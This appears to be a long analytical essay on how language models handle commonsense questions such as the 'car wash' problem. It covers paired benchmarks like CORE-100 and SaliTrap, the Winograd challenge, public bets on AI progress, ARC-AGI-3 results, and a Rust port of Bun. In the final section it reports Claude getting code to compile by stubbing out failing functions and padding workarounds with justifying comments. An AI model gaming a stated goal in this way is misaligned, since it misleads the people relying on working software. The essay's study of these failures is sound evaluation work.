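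The set also included rewrites in which the constraint no longer applied, and 11 of the 14 models did worse on these. This suggests that some models favored the constrained answer whether or not there was a reason for it. But the rewrites differed from the originals by about ten words in length, and the grading model had access to notes on the constraint, so the researchers built a stricter test.

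### A right answer from a cautious habit

The stricter test, CORE-100, has 100 pairs of scenarios. One pair differs only in whether the item to carry is a couch, which makes the constrained answer right, or a lamp, which makes the easy answer right. Two auditors checked that nothing else had changed. The researchers fixed the scenarios and the main analysis before querying any model, then ran each version seven times on each of ten models.

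They score a model by its selectivity:

S = p(constrained answer when the constraint applies) − p(same answer when it does not)

A model that always tracks the constraint scores 1, and one that ignores it scores 0. Claude Opus 4.6 scores 1.00 − 0.18 = 0.82, and GPT-5.4 scores 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61. The human raters score 0.965 − 0.098 = 0.867.

| Model | Constrained answer when the constraint applies | Same answer when it does not | Selectivity (95% interval) |
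|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 (0.82 to 0.92) |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.96 | 0.12 | 0.843 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 (0.75 to 0.89) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 (0.74 to 0.89) |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 (0.52 to 0.70) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 (0.31 to 0.51) |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first on the questions with a constraint but fourth on selectivity. In 19 of the 100 scenarios it usually gave the constrained answer to both versions, and in none did it usually miss a constraint that applied. The constrained answer tends to be the safer one, such as driving or hiring help, so a cautious model can get these questions right without noticing the constraint. This applies to some degree to all ten models. Each gave the constrained answer when no constraint applied more often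 than it missed a real one, so every model scored higher on ordinary accuracy than on the paired score.

The two error rates determine the size of this overstatement. If both versions count equally, overall accuracy is (1 + S)/2. Accuracy on the questions with a constraint is higher by half the difference between the false alarm rate and the miss rate. For GPT-5.4, that is (0.31 − 0.08)/2, or about 11 percentage points.

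Selectivity weights the two errors equally, though in practice one is often worse. Someone who drives to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while someone who walks to get the car washed has to go home and fetch the car. A model that habitually recommends driving may therefore give fairly good advice, even though the habit is a poor sign of understanding.

Li and colleagues stress that nine of the ten models are less selective than the raters. The difference is clear for the weaker models, but the 95% intervals for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 include the raters' score, and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores slightly above it. So four models available by July 2026 were about as good as trained people on questions of this form. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models lack the ability altogether, although choosing between two stated options is easier than giving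 advice unprompted.

### Why presence is the hardest constraint

The remaining misses are concentrated in scenarios like the car wash, where some object has to be at the destination.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Accuracy in the 500-prompt test | Constrained answer when it applies, CORE-100 | Same answer when it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | The car has to be at the car wash | 61.5% | 73% | 19% |
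| Capability | A person can't carry a sofa on foot | 91.0% | 92% | 21% |
| Validity | A car can't drive safely on a flat tire | 93.3% | 99.5% | 22% |
| Scope | A gas station may not repair tires | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21% |
| Procedure | The store is closed | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28% |

False alarms are about equally common for most kinds of constraint, so the low score for presence doesn't come from a general lack of caution. Li and colleagues don't establish the cause, but one plausible explanation is that the text gives fewer hints. The word "sofa" suggests weight and "flat tire" suggests a problem with driving, but nothing in the car wash question draws attention to where the car is. Walking also seems to work at first, since the person does reach the car wash. The problem appears only at the next step, so a model that stops at "how do I get there?" misses it.

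Part of the difference may come from how the researchers paired constraints with temptations. In the 500-prompt test, presence appears only with the temptations of nearness or speed, and nearness was the hardest temptation overall, with 74.0% accuracy. A model could therefore do badly on presence partly because short distances are a strong cue for walking.

The researchers conclude that frontier models haven't solved the car wash problem. This describes the average performance better than that of the best models. On CORE-100's presence scenarios, GPT-5.4 gave the constrained answer in 47% of its runs and Llama 4 Scout in 28%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave it every time. With 16 presence scenarios, a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional errors, but it shows that not all language models share this failure.

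### Impossible tasks surrounded by numbers

*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* introduced a tougher test, SaliTrap, in July 2026. In each of its 1,145 items, a user asks for help with something impossible, and about six numbers surround the request. In one, a worker has to carry 300 kilograms of sand in an open funnel, and the user asks how many trips this will take and what they will cost. In another, a shopper plans to pay a supermarket with game tokens from an amusement park. To pass, a model has to point out the problem and not produce the plan or the total.

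Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8% of the items. GPT-5.5 avoided it in 45.5%, and eight of the 12 models were below 30%. All 12 failed the same 207 items.

These rates don't measure how often models make such mistakes in everyday use, because the developers kept an item only after a model had failed it. If the model answered a draft correctly, another model rewrote the draft to hide the trap better. The paper acknowledges that the aim was to expose weaknesses. It gives no human score for the finished items, though a hurried reader might also miss a funnel among the prices and walking speeds. The ranking is uncertain too, because Claude Opus 4.7 helped write the items and judged answers during construction, which may have raised its score. It was also one of the four models whose failures qualified an item, which may have lowered its score.

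The researchers claim that the models have the missing knowledge but don't use it. They took cases in which four of the models had noticed the trap but done the task anyway, and gave the models the impossible premise without the task. The models rejected it in 90% to 97% of the cases. When the researchers kept the task but added a hint that the premise might be impossible, three of the models corrected 90% to 99% of the cases, but Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only 60%.

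This supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's, which calls the problem a failure of "elicitation, not competence". The researchers asked again only in cases where the model had already indicated that something was wrong. They didn't ask again about answers that went ahead without raising the problem in time, which were three times as common for Claude Opus 4.6 (41.1% of all items, compared with 13.2%). The bare statements were also all impossible, so a model that always answered "no" would have passed.

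### How one model can come first and near the bottom

DeepSeek V4 Pro has the highest selectivity on CORE-100 but avoided only 14.4% of the traps in SaliTrap. Of the four models tested on both, the two that scored highest on CORE-100 scored lowest on SaliTrap.

| Model | Selectivity, CORE-100 | Traps avoided, SaliTrap | Noticed the trap but did the task, SaliTrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.876 | 14.4% | 33.2% |
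| DeepSeek R1 | 0.843 | 23.8% | 16.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.816 | 44.5% | 13.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.610 | 41.2% | 21.1% |

Much of the difference comes from what the tests require. In CORE-100, the model only has to pick the right one of two actions. In SaliTrap, the user asks for a calculation, and the model has to refuse to do it. DeepSeek V4 Pro identified the impossible premise in at least 48% of the items, but in about two-thirds of those it still did the calculation, which counts as a failure. If a model says that a funnel can't hold sand and then estimates the cost, the user still gets the most important information. The SaliTrap score therefore measures how readily a model refuses requests as well as its common sense.

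The tests also treat false alarms differently. DeepSeek V4 Pro raised the fewest on CORE-100, which improved its selectivity. SaliTrap has no items in which the plan would work, so it doesn't reward a model for avoiding false alarms. Language may also matter, since CORE-100 is in English and the paper's SaliTrap examples are translated from Chinese. Four models are too few to show which difference matters most, and neither score alone shows how good DeepSeek V4 Pro's everyday judgment is.

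### Whether prompting removes the errors

Jo reported the largest improvement when he told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write out the situation, task, action and result, a method known as STAR. Right answers rose from 0 to 17 out of 20. Telling the model only that it was an expert adviser left the score at 0. Adding facts about the user to the four steps raised the score to 19, and adding more background raised it to 20, but these two gains are too small to mean much with 20 runs.

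The answers suggest that the method worked by getting the model to describe the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. The model had done so in all 17 successes. In the three failures it had described the task as getting the person there.

The gain did not carry over to a real product. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) tested the same four steps on the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6. With the steps in a ten-line prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 runs. With the steps in the prompt for Jo's interview coaching system, which is more than 60 lines long, it answered correctly in none of 20 runs with one user profile and six of 20 with another. Jo blames instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to state its conclusion before it has reasoned. In a separate trial, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk",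 went through the four steps and ended by telling the user to drive.

Whether the model answers before it reasons probably matters, but this experiment doesn't isolate that effect. With the profile that scored zero, the model never mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, even after stating its answer. The long prompt may have prevented the reasoning altogether, perhaps because it also asked for answers of 30 to 60 words. Jo didn't test Claude Sonnet 4.6 without the four steps, so some or all of the perfect score may be due to the newer model.

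*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* also reports large gains from a single added instruction. When told to check first whether the tools and conditions made the task possible, GLM-5.1 avoided 57.4% of the traps, up from 25.9%, and DeepSeek V4 Pro avoided 42.5%, up from 13.4%. But every item contains a trap, and the researchers didn't check whether the models began to reject tasks that were possible.

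Li and colleagues did make this check, trying three general instructions on four models: to think step by step, to list the conditions for reaching the goal, and to break the goal into steps. Only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into steps raised its score by 0.04. When GPT-5.4 was told to list the conditions, its accuracy on questions with a constraint almost stayed the same, but it gave the constrained answer without reason 5 percentage points more often. A fourth instruction, to imagine that the most obvious resource was missing, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53.

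The researchers' data only partly support their conclusion that the gains from apparently effective fixes largely vanish under paired scoring. In the 500-prompt test, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right on all ten runs from 65.8% to 74.8%. It improved both when the constraint applied (71.8% to 82.4%) and when it didn't (58.9% to 70.9%), so greater caution can't explain the gain. Llama 4 Scout is a better example of a misleading average, because its overall score rose while its score on the questions with a constraint fell from 66.9% to 57.0%.

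The format of CORE-100 may also have made the instructions less effective, because it requires the choice on the first line of the answer. A model that hasn't reasoned before writing that line commits itself in the way Jo describes. DeepSeek R1, the only model with a reliable gain, does reason before its visible answer. But GPT-OSS-120B does too, and none of the three instructions reliably helped it, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

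Stating the missing fact works much better than telling a model to look for it. When Li and colleagues added a clause such as "the couch is far too heavy to carry", all ten models chose correctly at least 95% of the time. An irrelevant clause of the same length made almost no difference. So the models can use the fact when it is stated, but the weaker ones often fail to supply it themselves. A general instruction can sometimes help with this, as in Jo's first study, but the paired results show that it often doesn't.

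### What a sound test needs

None of these experiments settles how reliable a model is. The easiest improvement is to run each question more times. A tester needs 59 right answers in a row to be fairly confident that a model gets a question right at least 95% of the time. But a perfect record on one question is weak evidence of how the model will do on another, so it is usually better to test more scenarios with several runs each.

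Each scenario also needs a counterpart without the constraint, and the grader has to judge each version by its own correct answer. When Li and colleagues gave a grading model notes on the constraint and had it grade answers to both versions, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the unconstrained versions as wrong. With notes that contained only the question and the correct answer, it made no such errors.

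People should check the scenarios before they are given to any model, and a second group that had no part in choosing them should provide the human baseline. Ideally the baseline would include both people who answer quickly and people with a reason to think, because results differed so much between the Rapidata participants and the paid raters. The questions also have to be new. The CORE-100 models answered in July 2026, five months after the car wash question spread, and now that the paper describes how such pairs work, developers can train on similar ones.

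Finally, the tester has to report the exact prompt, the reasoning setting and whether the answer comes before or after the reasoning. Li and colleagues used each provider's default and didn't test whether more reasoning raises selectivity. Running the same pairs with reasoning on and off, and with the answer first and last, would show how much of GPT-5.4's low score is due to the test setup rather than the model.

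## Retesting old failures on newer models

Li and colleagues studied the car wash error with paired questions, an idea older than today's language models. In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense built from pairs of nearly identical sentences. Programs scored close to chance in 2016 but about 90% by the end of 2019. In *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Kocijan, Davis and colleagues concluded that the systems that passed had not acquired common sense.

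### The Winograd schemas

The challenge takes its name from an example in Terry Winograd's 1972 doctoral thesis: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Readers take "they" to mean the councilmen. If "feared" is changed to "advocated", they take it to mean the demonstrators. Only one word has changed, so readers seem to rely on what they know about why a council would refuse a permit. Levesque thought a machine would need similar knowledge. He preferred such sentences to the Turing test because they were very easy to mark and, he believed, hard to game.

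The pairs also guard against shortcuts. The examiner picks one sentence from each pair at random. A program that always chooses the person mentioned last is right about one sentence and wrong about the other, so it scores 50% on average, the same as guessing. People score around 95%. Levesque's rules also exclude pairs that can be solved using common word associations. A pair with a sentence about a racecar that zoomed by a school bus because "it" was going so fast would break the rules, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together.

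In the only competition, held in 2016, six programs were tested on 60 similar pronoun problems taken from published writing. The best answered 58% correctly. Most of the others relied on knowledge their developers had added for the examples published in advance, and did no better than chance on new ones. Systems built on large language models then improved quickly, scoring 72.5% on the standard set of 273 sentences in May 2019 and 90.1% that November. Developers trained these systems on large amounts of ordinary text, and then often on Winograd-style sentences. The team that reached 90.1% had collected about 44,000 such sentences from paid online workers.

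Kocijan and colleagues give several reasons for thinking that these scores overstate what the systems understood. Other researchers had found that simple word patterns revealed the answers to 37 of the 273 sentences. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed. A system can link "repaired" to the roof just because people talk about repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. When a separate team adjusted the scoring, the training and the test sentences to remove such advantages, the systems' performance dropped significantly.

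The test's creators had also assumed that a program could work out what the pronouns referred to only by using the knowledge people use. They now call this a mistake. A model trained on pronoun problems may apply the fact that large things don't fit into small containers when interpreting "it", but not when planning how to pack a box.

Levesque and the test's other developers had expected any system that passed it to have a reasonable amount of common sense, but they changed their minds after systems passed. This resembles Sotala's claim that later successes on his examples would count for nothing. The case for discounting success is stronger here, because some researchers had predicted the outcome. In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter wrote to Davis that the test would produce clever brute-force techniques that did nothing for understanding. Another researcher, Ed Hovy, said that a smart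 graduate student could probably solve it, and Vid Kocijan was a graduate student when he built the first system that did much better than chance.

The evidence from the adjusted tests, however, concerns only systems that developers had trained specifically on this kind of problem. Kocijan and colleagues note that it doesn't apply to later models that learned from ordinary text alone. It shows that a model can pass a commonsense test by means other than common sense, but it doesn't show whether GPT-3 and its successors did so.

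### Two lists of failures and a rerun

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, who both co-wrote that paper, were also collecting failures of the newest language models while the Winograd scores were rising. In January 2020 Marcus published a list of simple prompts that OpenAI's GPT-2 had continued badly. In GPT-2's continuations, adding another trophy to two on a table made five, someone who grew up in Hamburg spoke fluent English, and a broken water bottle leaked beer.

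GPT-3, released later that year, avoided many of these errors. In August, Marcus and Davis published a second list of errors in *MIT Technology Review*. In one example, a thirsty person with a cold accidentally pours a teaspoon of grape juice into some cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." In another, GPT-3 had a lawyer with a stained suit go to court in a bathing suit.

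Scott Alexander ran the prompts on a newer version of GPT-3 in June 2022. He reports in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet* that it correctly answered five to seven of nine prompts that GPT-2 had failed, depending on how strict the grading was, and 4.5 of six that early GPT-3 had failed. The half point was for the prompt about the lawyer, who still wore the bathing suit but now recognized that it was normally inappropriate. Alexander also tried a similar example for each prompt, to check that OpenAI hadn't just trained the model on Marcus's wording.

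The grading left a lot of room for judgment. The model wrote that someone from Trenton, New Jersey, spoke fluent Spanish, an answer Marcus had counted as an error. Alexander thought this was a sensible guess, because Americans rarely tell one another that they speak fluent English. He counted the Hamburg prompt as a clear success, although the model wrote that the speaker was fluent in German "but I am not a native speaker", which is odd for someone who grew up in Hamburg.

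Some of the failures also depended on how the prompt was worded. These models continued a passage, and it wasn't always clear that the passage was a test. Marcus's prompt about keys left at a pub ended with "My keys are now", and the newer model completed the sentence by putting them in the speaker's purse. When Alexander asked directly where the keys were, it correctly answered that they were on the table in the bar.

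Alexander argued that none of Marcus's examples revealed a permanent limit, because each was fixed within a year or two. He added that language models might still lack something people have, as Marcus claimed.

In *What does it mean when an AI fails*, Marcus agreed that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given example correctly. But he saw "zero qualitative change", because he thought OpenAI had fixed some of the examples without fixing the kinds of failure they illustrated: errors in biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, losing track of objects and people, and non sequiturs. Davis had just produced another such error by reusing one of his and Marcus's earlier examples. He told GPT-3 that Sally's cow had died yesterday, asked when it would be alive again, and told the model to think step by step. The model's answer included a few hours for the burial and nine months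 for the birth of a new cow.

Both men could be right, because they used different standards. Alexander counted how many old examples the model now got right, while Marcus considered a kind of failure unsolved as long as he could find new examples of it. By Marcus's standard, a model that makes one such mistake in 10,000 questions has made no more progress than one that fails half the time. A better measure would be how often a model fails on new questions of each kind, but neither of them had this figure in 2022.

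### Two selection effects

Marcus relayed Davis's objection to Alexander's method. Alexander had retested only questions that the old version got wrong, so he couldn't detect whether the new version failed any that the old one got right. Davis ran the full set from the *Technology Review* article and found a much smaller improvement. The newer model gave fewer bizarre answers and corrected some old failures, but it also got some questions wrong that the old version had answered correctly. Marcus's post doesn't give the counts.

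Such a retest can also show progress that hasn't happened, as can a benchmark built from a model's mistakes. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of getting each of 100 questions right, and a tester asks them all twice.

| First attempt | Right on the second | Wrong on the second |
|---|---|---|
| 50 right | 25 | 25 |
| 50 wrong | 25 | 25 |

If a model answers each of 100 questions correctly half the time, it will score about 50% on both a first test and a retest. A tester who repeats only the 50 failures will see about 25 of them "fixed" and miss the 25 or so answers that went from right to wrong. This illusion of improvement gets stronger as models get better. A model that answers every question correctly 90% of the time will appear to fix 90% of its failures on a retest.

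This especially weakens Alexander's second result. A model that answered each prompt correctly half the time would have about a one-in-three chance of getting at least four of six past failures right, without any improvement. Chance is a less likely explanation for the GPT-2 results, since GPT-2 had given wild answers to very simple prompts, and Marcus himself agreed that GPT-3 was better.

There was also a problem with how Marcus and Davis chose their prompts, which they disclosed in the notes published with their experiments. They first tried the prompts on AI Dungeon, a text adventure game powered by a version of GPT-3, then dropped those the game handled reasonably well and kept no record of them. On the 157 examples they then ran on GPT-3 itself, the model succeeded 71 times, failed 70 times and gave 16 flawed answers, totals that Marcus and Davis themselves called "essentially meaningless".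 One blogger objected that nobody could say how many successes they had discarded for each failure they recorded.

The same numbers show how large the effect of selection can be. AI Dungeon had failed on the prompts that survived the filter, yet GPT-3 got nearly half the examples right. Nobody had built a better model in between, so the gain came from chance and from differences between two versions of GPT-3. A retest on a new release would include the same kind of gain.

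Marcus and Davis worked this way because OpenAI never gave them the access they asked for in 2020, so they depended on favors from people who had it. They were looking for weaknesses, not estimating an error rate, and their examples are good evidence that GPT-3 had those weaknesses. SimpleBench is better evidence for claims about progress because its testers run every question on every model.

### The GPT-4 bet that nobody took

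Marcus ended his reply by offering to bet that, if OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4 and it was basically the same design with more data, they would find lots of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he also expected them to find many problems. Marcus later called it a "sucker bet". The bet as worded couldn't have settled much anyway, because finding "lots of examples" doesn't show how many attempts it took.

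Alexander offered five forecasts instead. The one closest to everyday questions was that before 2030 someone would release a language model based on deep learning that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning. He suggested that it might beat a ten-year-old on such questions, and gave this a 66% chance. Marcus, in *Does AI really need a paradigm shift*, complained that "deep learning based" was too vague to exclude much, since it could describe a hybrid in which deep learning was only one part.

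Marcus did accept the last two forecasts, which were about AGI. Alexander gave a 40% chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, while Marcus thought it 90% likely that the field needed one. Marcus also gave an 80% chance that AGI would need to include symbol manipulation, in which a program applies explicit rules to stored statements. He read Alexander's forecast as implying 34%. These bets have no deadline and can't be settled until most people agree that AGI exists. Such agreement is difficult to reach, as the argument over GPT-6 Astra shows.

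Alexander also asked a five-year-old Marcus's questions. The child got 73% right, compared with 63% for GPT-3. Alexander took this as a sign that a mind can make such mistakes without lacking a basic faculty. One child is too small a sample to draw many conclusions from about children, and the comparison was unfair to GPT-3 if the questions included ones that Marcus and Davis had kept because a version of the model failed them.

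### The image bet

Alexander made a bet about AI-generated pictures with one of his readers, Vitor, on clearer terms than the bet on GPT-4. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, often drew everything a prompt mentioned but combined the parts wrongly. When asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it put the lipstick on the astronaut. Vitor thought the problem was "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building a general intelligence, while Alexander expected ordinary progress to solve it.

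In June 2022, Alexander and his opponent agreed on five image prompts for a bet, with $100 at stake. One prompt asked for a stained-glass picture set in a library, where a raven with a key in its mouth sits on a woman's shoulder. Three others asked for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat; a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail; and a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball. On June 1, 2025, the best available model would generate ten pictures for each prompt. Alexander would win if, for at least three prompts, at least one of the ten pictures was right in every detail. Gwern, a writer well known for work on AI scaling, would settle any disagreement.

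Alexander declared victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had drawn the cat, the llama and the basketball correctly, though he had replaced the people with robots because Imagen wouldn't generate people. Readers objected, and the data-labeling company Surge AI had its staff grade the pictures. The staff accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, the robot didn't look much like a farmer, and its basketball was closer to orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

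| Date of test | Model | Prompts right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 of 5 (Alexander), 1 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 (Surge AI) |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 of 5 (Alexander) |
| June 2025 | ChatGPT 4o | 5 of 5 (Alexander) |

Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that Gwern agreed Alexander had won. Alexander's opponents had underestimated progress over the three years, though many forecasters had expected too much in the first half. The community forecast for Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) was 90%, but the answer was no. People also disagreed about close cases until the end. The forum post *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* gave Imagen 3 four out of five, one more than Alexander did.

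The terms were generous enough that a fairly unreliable model could have won. A model that draws each prompt correctly only one time in ten has a 65% chance of getting at least one good picture in ten attempts at a prompt, and about a 77% chance of doing so for three or more of the five prompts. ChatGPT 4o did better than the terms required, getting all five right on the first try.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus granted that Alexander had won the specifics of the bet but disputed the suggestion that AI had mastered compositionality, roughly the ability to build and understand wholes from their parts. Alexander's own post partly supports Marcus's objection. Alexander asked ChatGPT 4o for a fox wearing lipstick, holding a red basketball and reading a newspaper with a given headline, with a raven on its shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. The model couldn't quite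 do it, although most of these elements came from prompts it had just drawn correctly. Alexander compared the failure to a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

The bet is better evidence than the reruns of Marcus's lists, because the two men agreed on the prompts, the passing score and the date before they saw the results. Ordinary development removed a failure that Vitor had expected to last until AGI. The model still failed on more complex prompts, so the improvement was a matter of degree, as Alexander had argued.

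### ARC-AGI-3 from May to September 2026

A much faster improvement came in 2026 on ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar puzzle games at the center of the argument over GPT-6 Astra. Their designers left out the everyday cultural knowledge that the car wash question depends on, so success at them isn't direct evidence of common sense. They are relevant here because ARC Prize published a detailed diagnosis of the models' errors, and a newer model did far better four months later.

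ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on May 1, covered 160 recorded games. GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 0.18%. The researchers wrote down a winning strategy for each game, had AI coding tools compare it with the model's written reasoning, and checked the findings by hand. They found three common errors:

- The model noticed what an action did but didn't work out the rule behind it. In one game Opus 4.7 learned that one action rotated a bucket and another poured paint, but never combined them to copy the target picture.
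- The model mistook the game for one it knew. GPT-5.5 treated a puzzle about combining keys as the arcade game Breakout.
- The model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 finished one level while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It carried the belief into the next level and never recovered.

The second error resembles the template matching that Sotala blames for everyday failures. In *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, The Decoder expected the analysis to strengthen the case of critics who regard language models as sophisticated pattern matchers.

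OpenAI then found, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), that the test setup had caused part of the trouble. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew long. The model had to work out the game again at each turn, with only brief notes to help. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old moves instead of deleting them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in blaming the setup, but it tested the same model both ways, and ARC Prize now reports scores from a similar setup alongside those from its own.

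A model that can't remember its earlier reasoning will have trouble combining two discoveries into a rule, so some of the errors that looked like a missing ability in May were probably failures of memory. But the setup can't explain all the errors, since even with both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored below the 48% that OpenAI estimated for the average human tester. That average is compatible with ARC Prize's statement that people can solve all the games, which means that at least two people solved each one.

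On September 3, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8%. These are the scores to compare, because both models used the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports, including one of TNW's own, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with the 99.9% that Astra scored with a harness suited to OpenAI's system.

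| GPT-6 Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Harness suited to OpenAI's system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapted harness, Astra scored at least 96.7% at every setting, so keeping its memory helped more than extra reasoning did. In the standard harness, it depended on the notes it chose to keep. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes these notes as unusually precise, with objects, rules and planned moves in a compact notation that Astra made up as it played. Better notes may account for part of its gain there. In May, the models had failed to work out a game's rules and write them down.

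The change shows that an error may not be permanent, even when it has been carefully diagnosed and every current model makes it. Everyday failures may not disappear as quickly. ARC-AGI-3 is closer to what developers can train on than everyday questions are, because a program scores every game, and companies had time after its release in March to prepare for games of this type.

### Later answers to the car wash question

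The retests of the car wash question are much less systematic. In the largest series, a blogger asked consumer chatbots a version with a dirty car and a car wash 100 feet away, once in each setting. By May 3 the series had 89 runs, according to chorrocks's *The Carwash Test, Part II*. Of the 51 newest answers, 21 (41%) were wrong, compared with 34% of the 38 earlier ones. The newer batch included chatbots from more companies, so the increase doesn't show that models got worse.

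The results for several of the newer models depended on the setting:

| Model | Quick mode | Reasoning mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 | Wrong | Right | — |
| GPT-5.4 | Wrong | Wrong | — |
| Grok 4.3 | Right | Right | Wrong |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | Wrong | Wrong | — |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | — | — | Right |

With reasoning off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all gave the same wrong answer, word for word. The blogger chorrocks infers that the four share a single response path in the ChatGPT interface. If so, this is one failure, and counting it four times exaggerates how common the error is. GPT-5.2 answered correctly with reasoning off in Microsoft's Copilot, but there the blogger had also told it to use only its own reasoning, so either the product or the instruction could explain the difference.

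GPT-5.2's results also show why a tester has to keep the reasoning setting constant. *"Car Wash" test with 53 models*, felix089's online post about Opper's February experiment, lists GPT-5.2 among the models that were wrong in all ten runs. In May it answered correctly with reasoning switched on. Someone comparing the two results might conclude that OpenAI had fixed the model, when the tester had only used a different mode.

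DeepSeek R1 seemed to improve and Mistral's default model seemed to get worse. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its reasoning, then called the question a riddle and told the user to walk. In May it again called the question a riddle but answered "drive". Mistral's new default model got the question wrong in two modes and gave no definite answer in a third, though its predecessor had been right in two of three. With one run per setting, neither change is certain. A model that is right half the time has a one-in-four chance of failing one run and passing the next. chorrocks retested settings that had passed as well as ones that had failed, so the series could detect the kind of backsliding that Davis warned about.

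Later results look better. In one poll on Opper's website, GPT-5.6 Sol, Kimi K3 and two other models all chose to drive, and GPT-5.6 Sol explained that the car itself had to be there. In another Opper poll, Claude Opus 4.8 chose to drive and GPT-5.5 chose to walk. Opper also shows GPT-5.5 choosing to drive when a user changed the distance to 100 meters. Each poll is a single run, so GPT-5.5's two answers may differ only by chance. In Opper's *AI Roundtable Poll*, where the options also included "Yes" and "No", Claude Opus 4.6 chose to take the car, while another model called walking "the more sensible default".

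These variants all change the distance or the wording but keep the car wash, so contamination could explain some of the right answers. chorrocks acknowledges that this could be why the Claude models did well. Li and colleagues' CORE-100 pairs are a much better test, because most of them have nothing to do with car washes.

GPT-5.4 did badly in both kinds of test. In both modes, it told the blogger to walk, adding that driving 100 feet to wash a dirty car "is how a joke starts". It also answered wrongly in about half its runs on Li and colleagues' similar scenarios. The car wash question had been famous for months by then, and Claude Opus 4.6, an older model, made no errors on the same scenarios. A model's release date alone is therefore a poor guide to whether it still makes this mistake.

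## How models that fail easy questions perform in real work

Wrong answers about car washes matter to the forecasts mainly if similar errors slow software and AI research. In the best-documented cases from 2026, models did huge amounts of engineering with few people involved. They did much worse at deciding what was worth doing and when a job was finished. A few of their faults resemble the car wash error, but most look more like gaps in specialist knowledge or research judgment.

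### Porting Bun to Rust

Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript code, and people download it more than 22 million times a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust, mostly using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. Zig leaves memory management to the programmer, and many of Bun's crashes came from memory mistakes of a kind that Rust's compiler often rejects. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, estimates that the translation would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year. It took Claude 11 days, with about 64 copies running at the peak, and cost around $165,000 at list prices.

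Only one engineer, Sumner, supervised the work, but he did so closely. He first spent about three hours with Claude on a guide to translating common patterns, then tried the procedure on three of the 1,448 files. For most of the 11 days he read the output for problems, and when he found one he changed the instructions instead of fixing the code by hand. At least two other copies of Claude reviewed the code each copy wrote. The reviewers saw only the changes and were told to assume they were wrong. Bun also had a test suite with more than a million checks, which worked on the new version because the tests were written in a third language.

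One early error was much like the car wash error. Sumner wanted the code to compile, and Claude got it to compile by substituting empty stand-ins for the functions that caused errors. This met the stated goal but ignored the unstated one, that the program should work. Claude had also begun writing long comments to justify its workarounds, so Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation. Both problems stopped within a few hours. A general instruction was enough here, as one would expect if the model had the relevant knowledge but wasn't applying it.

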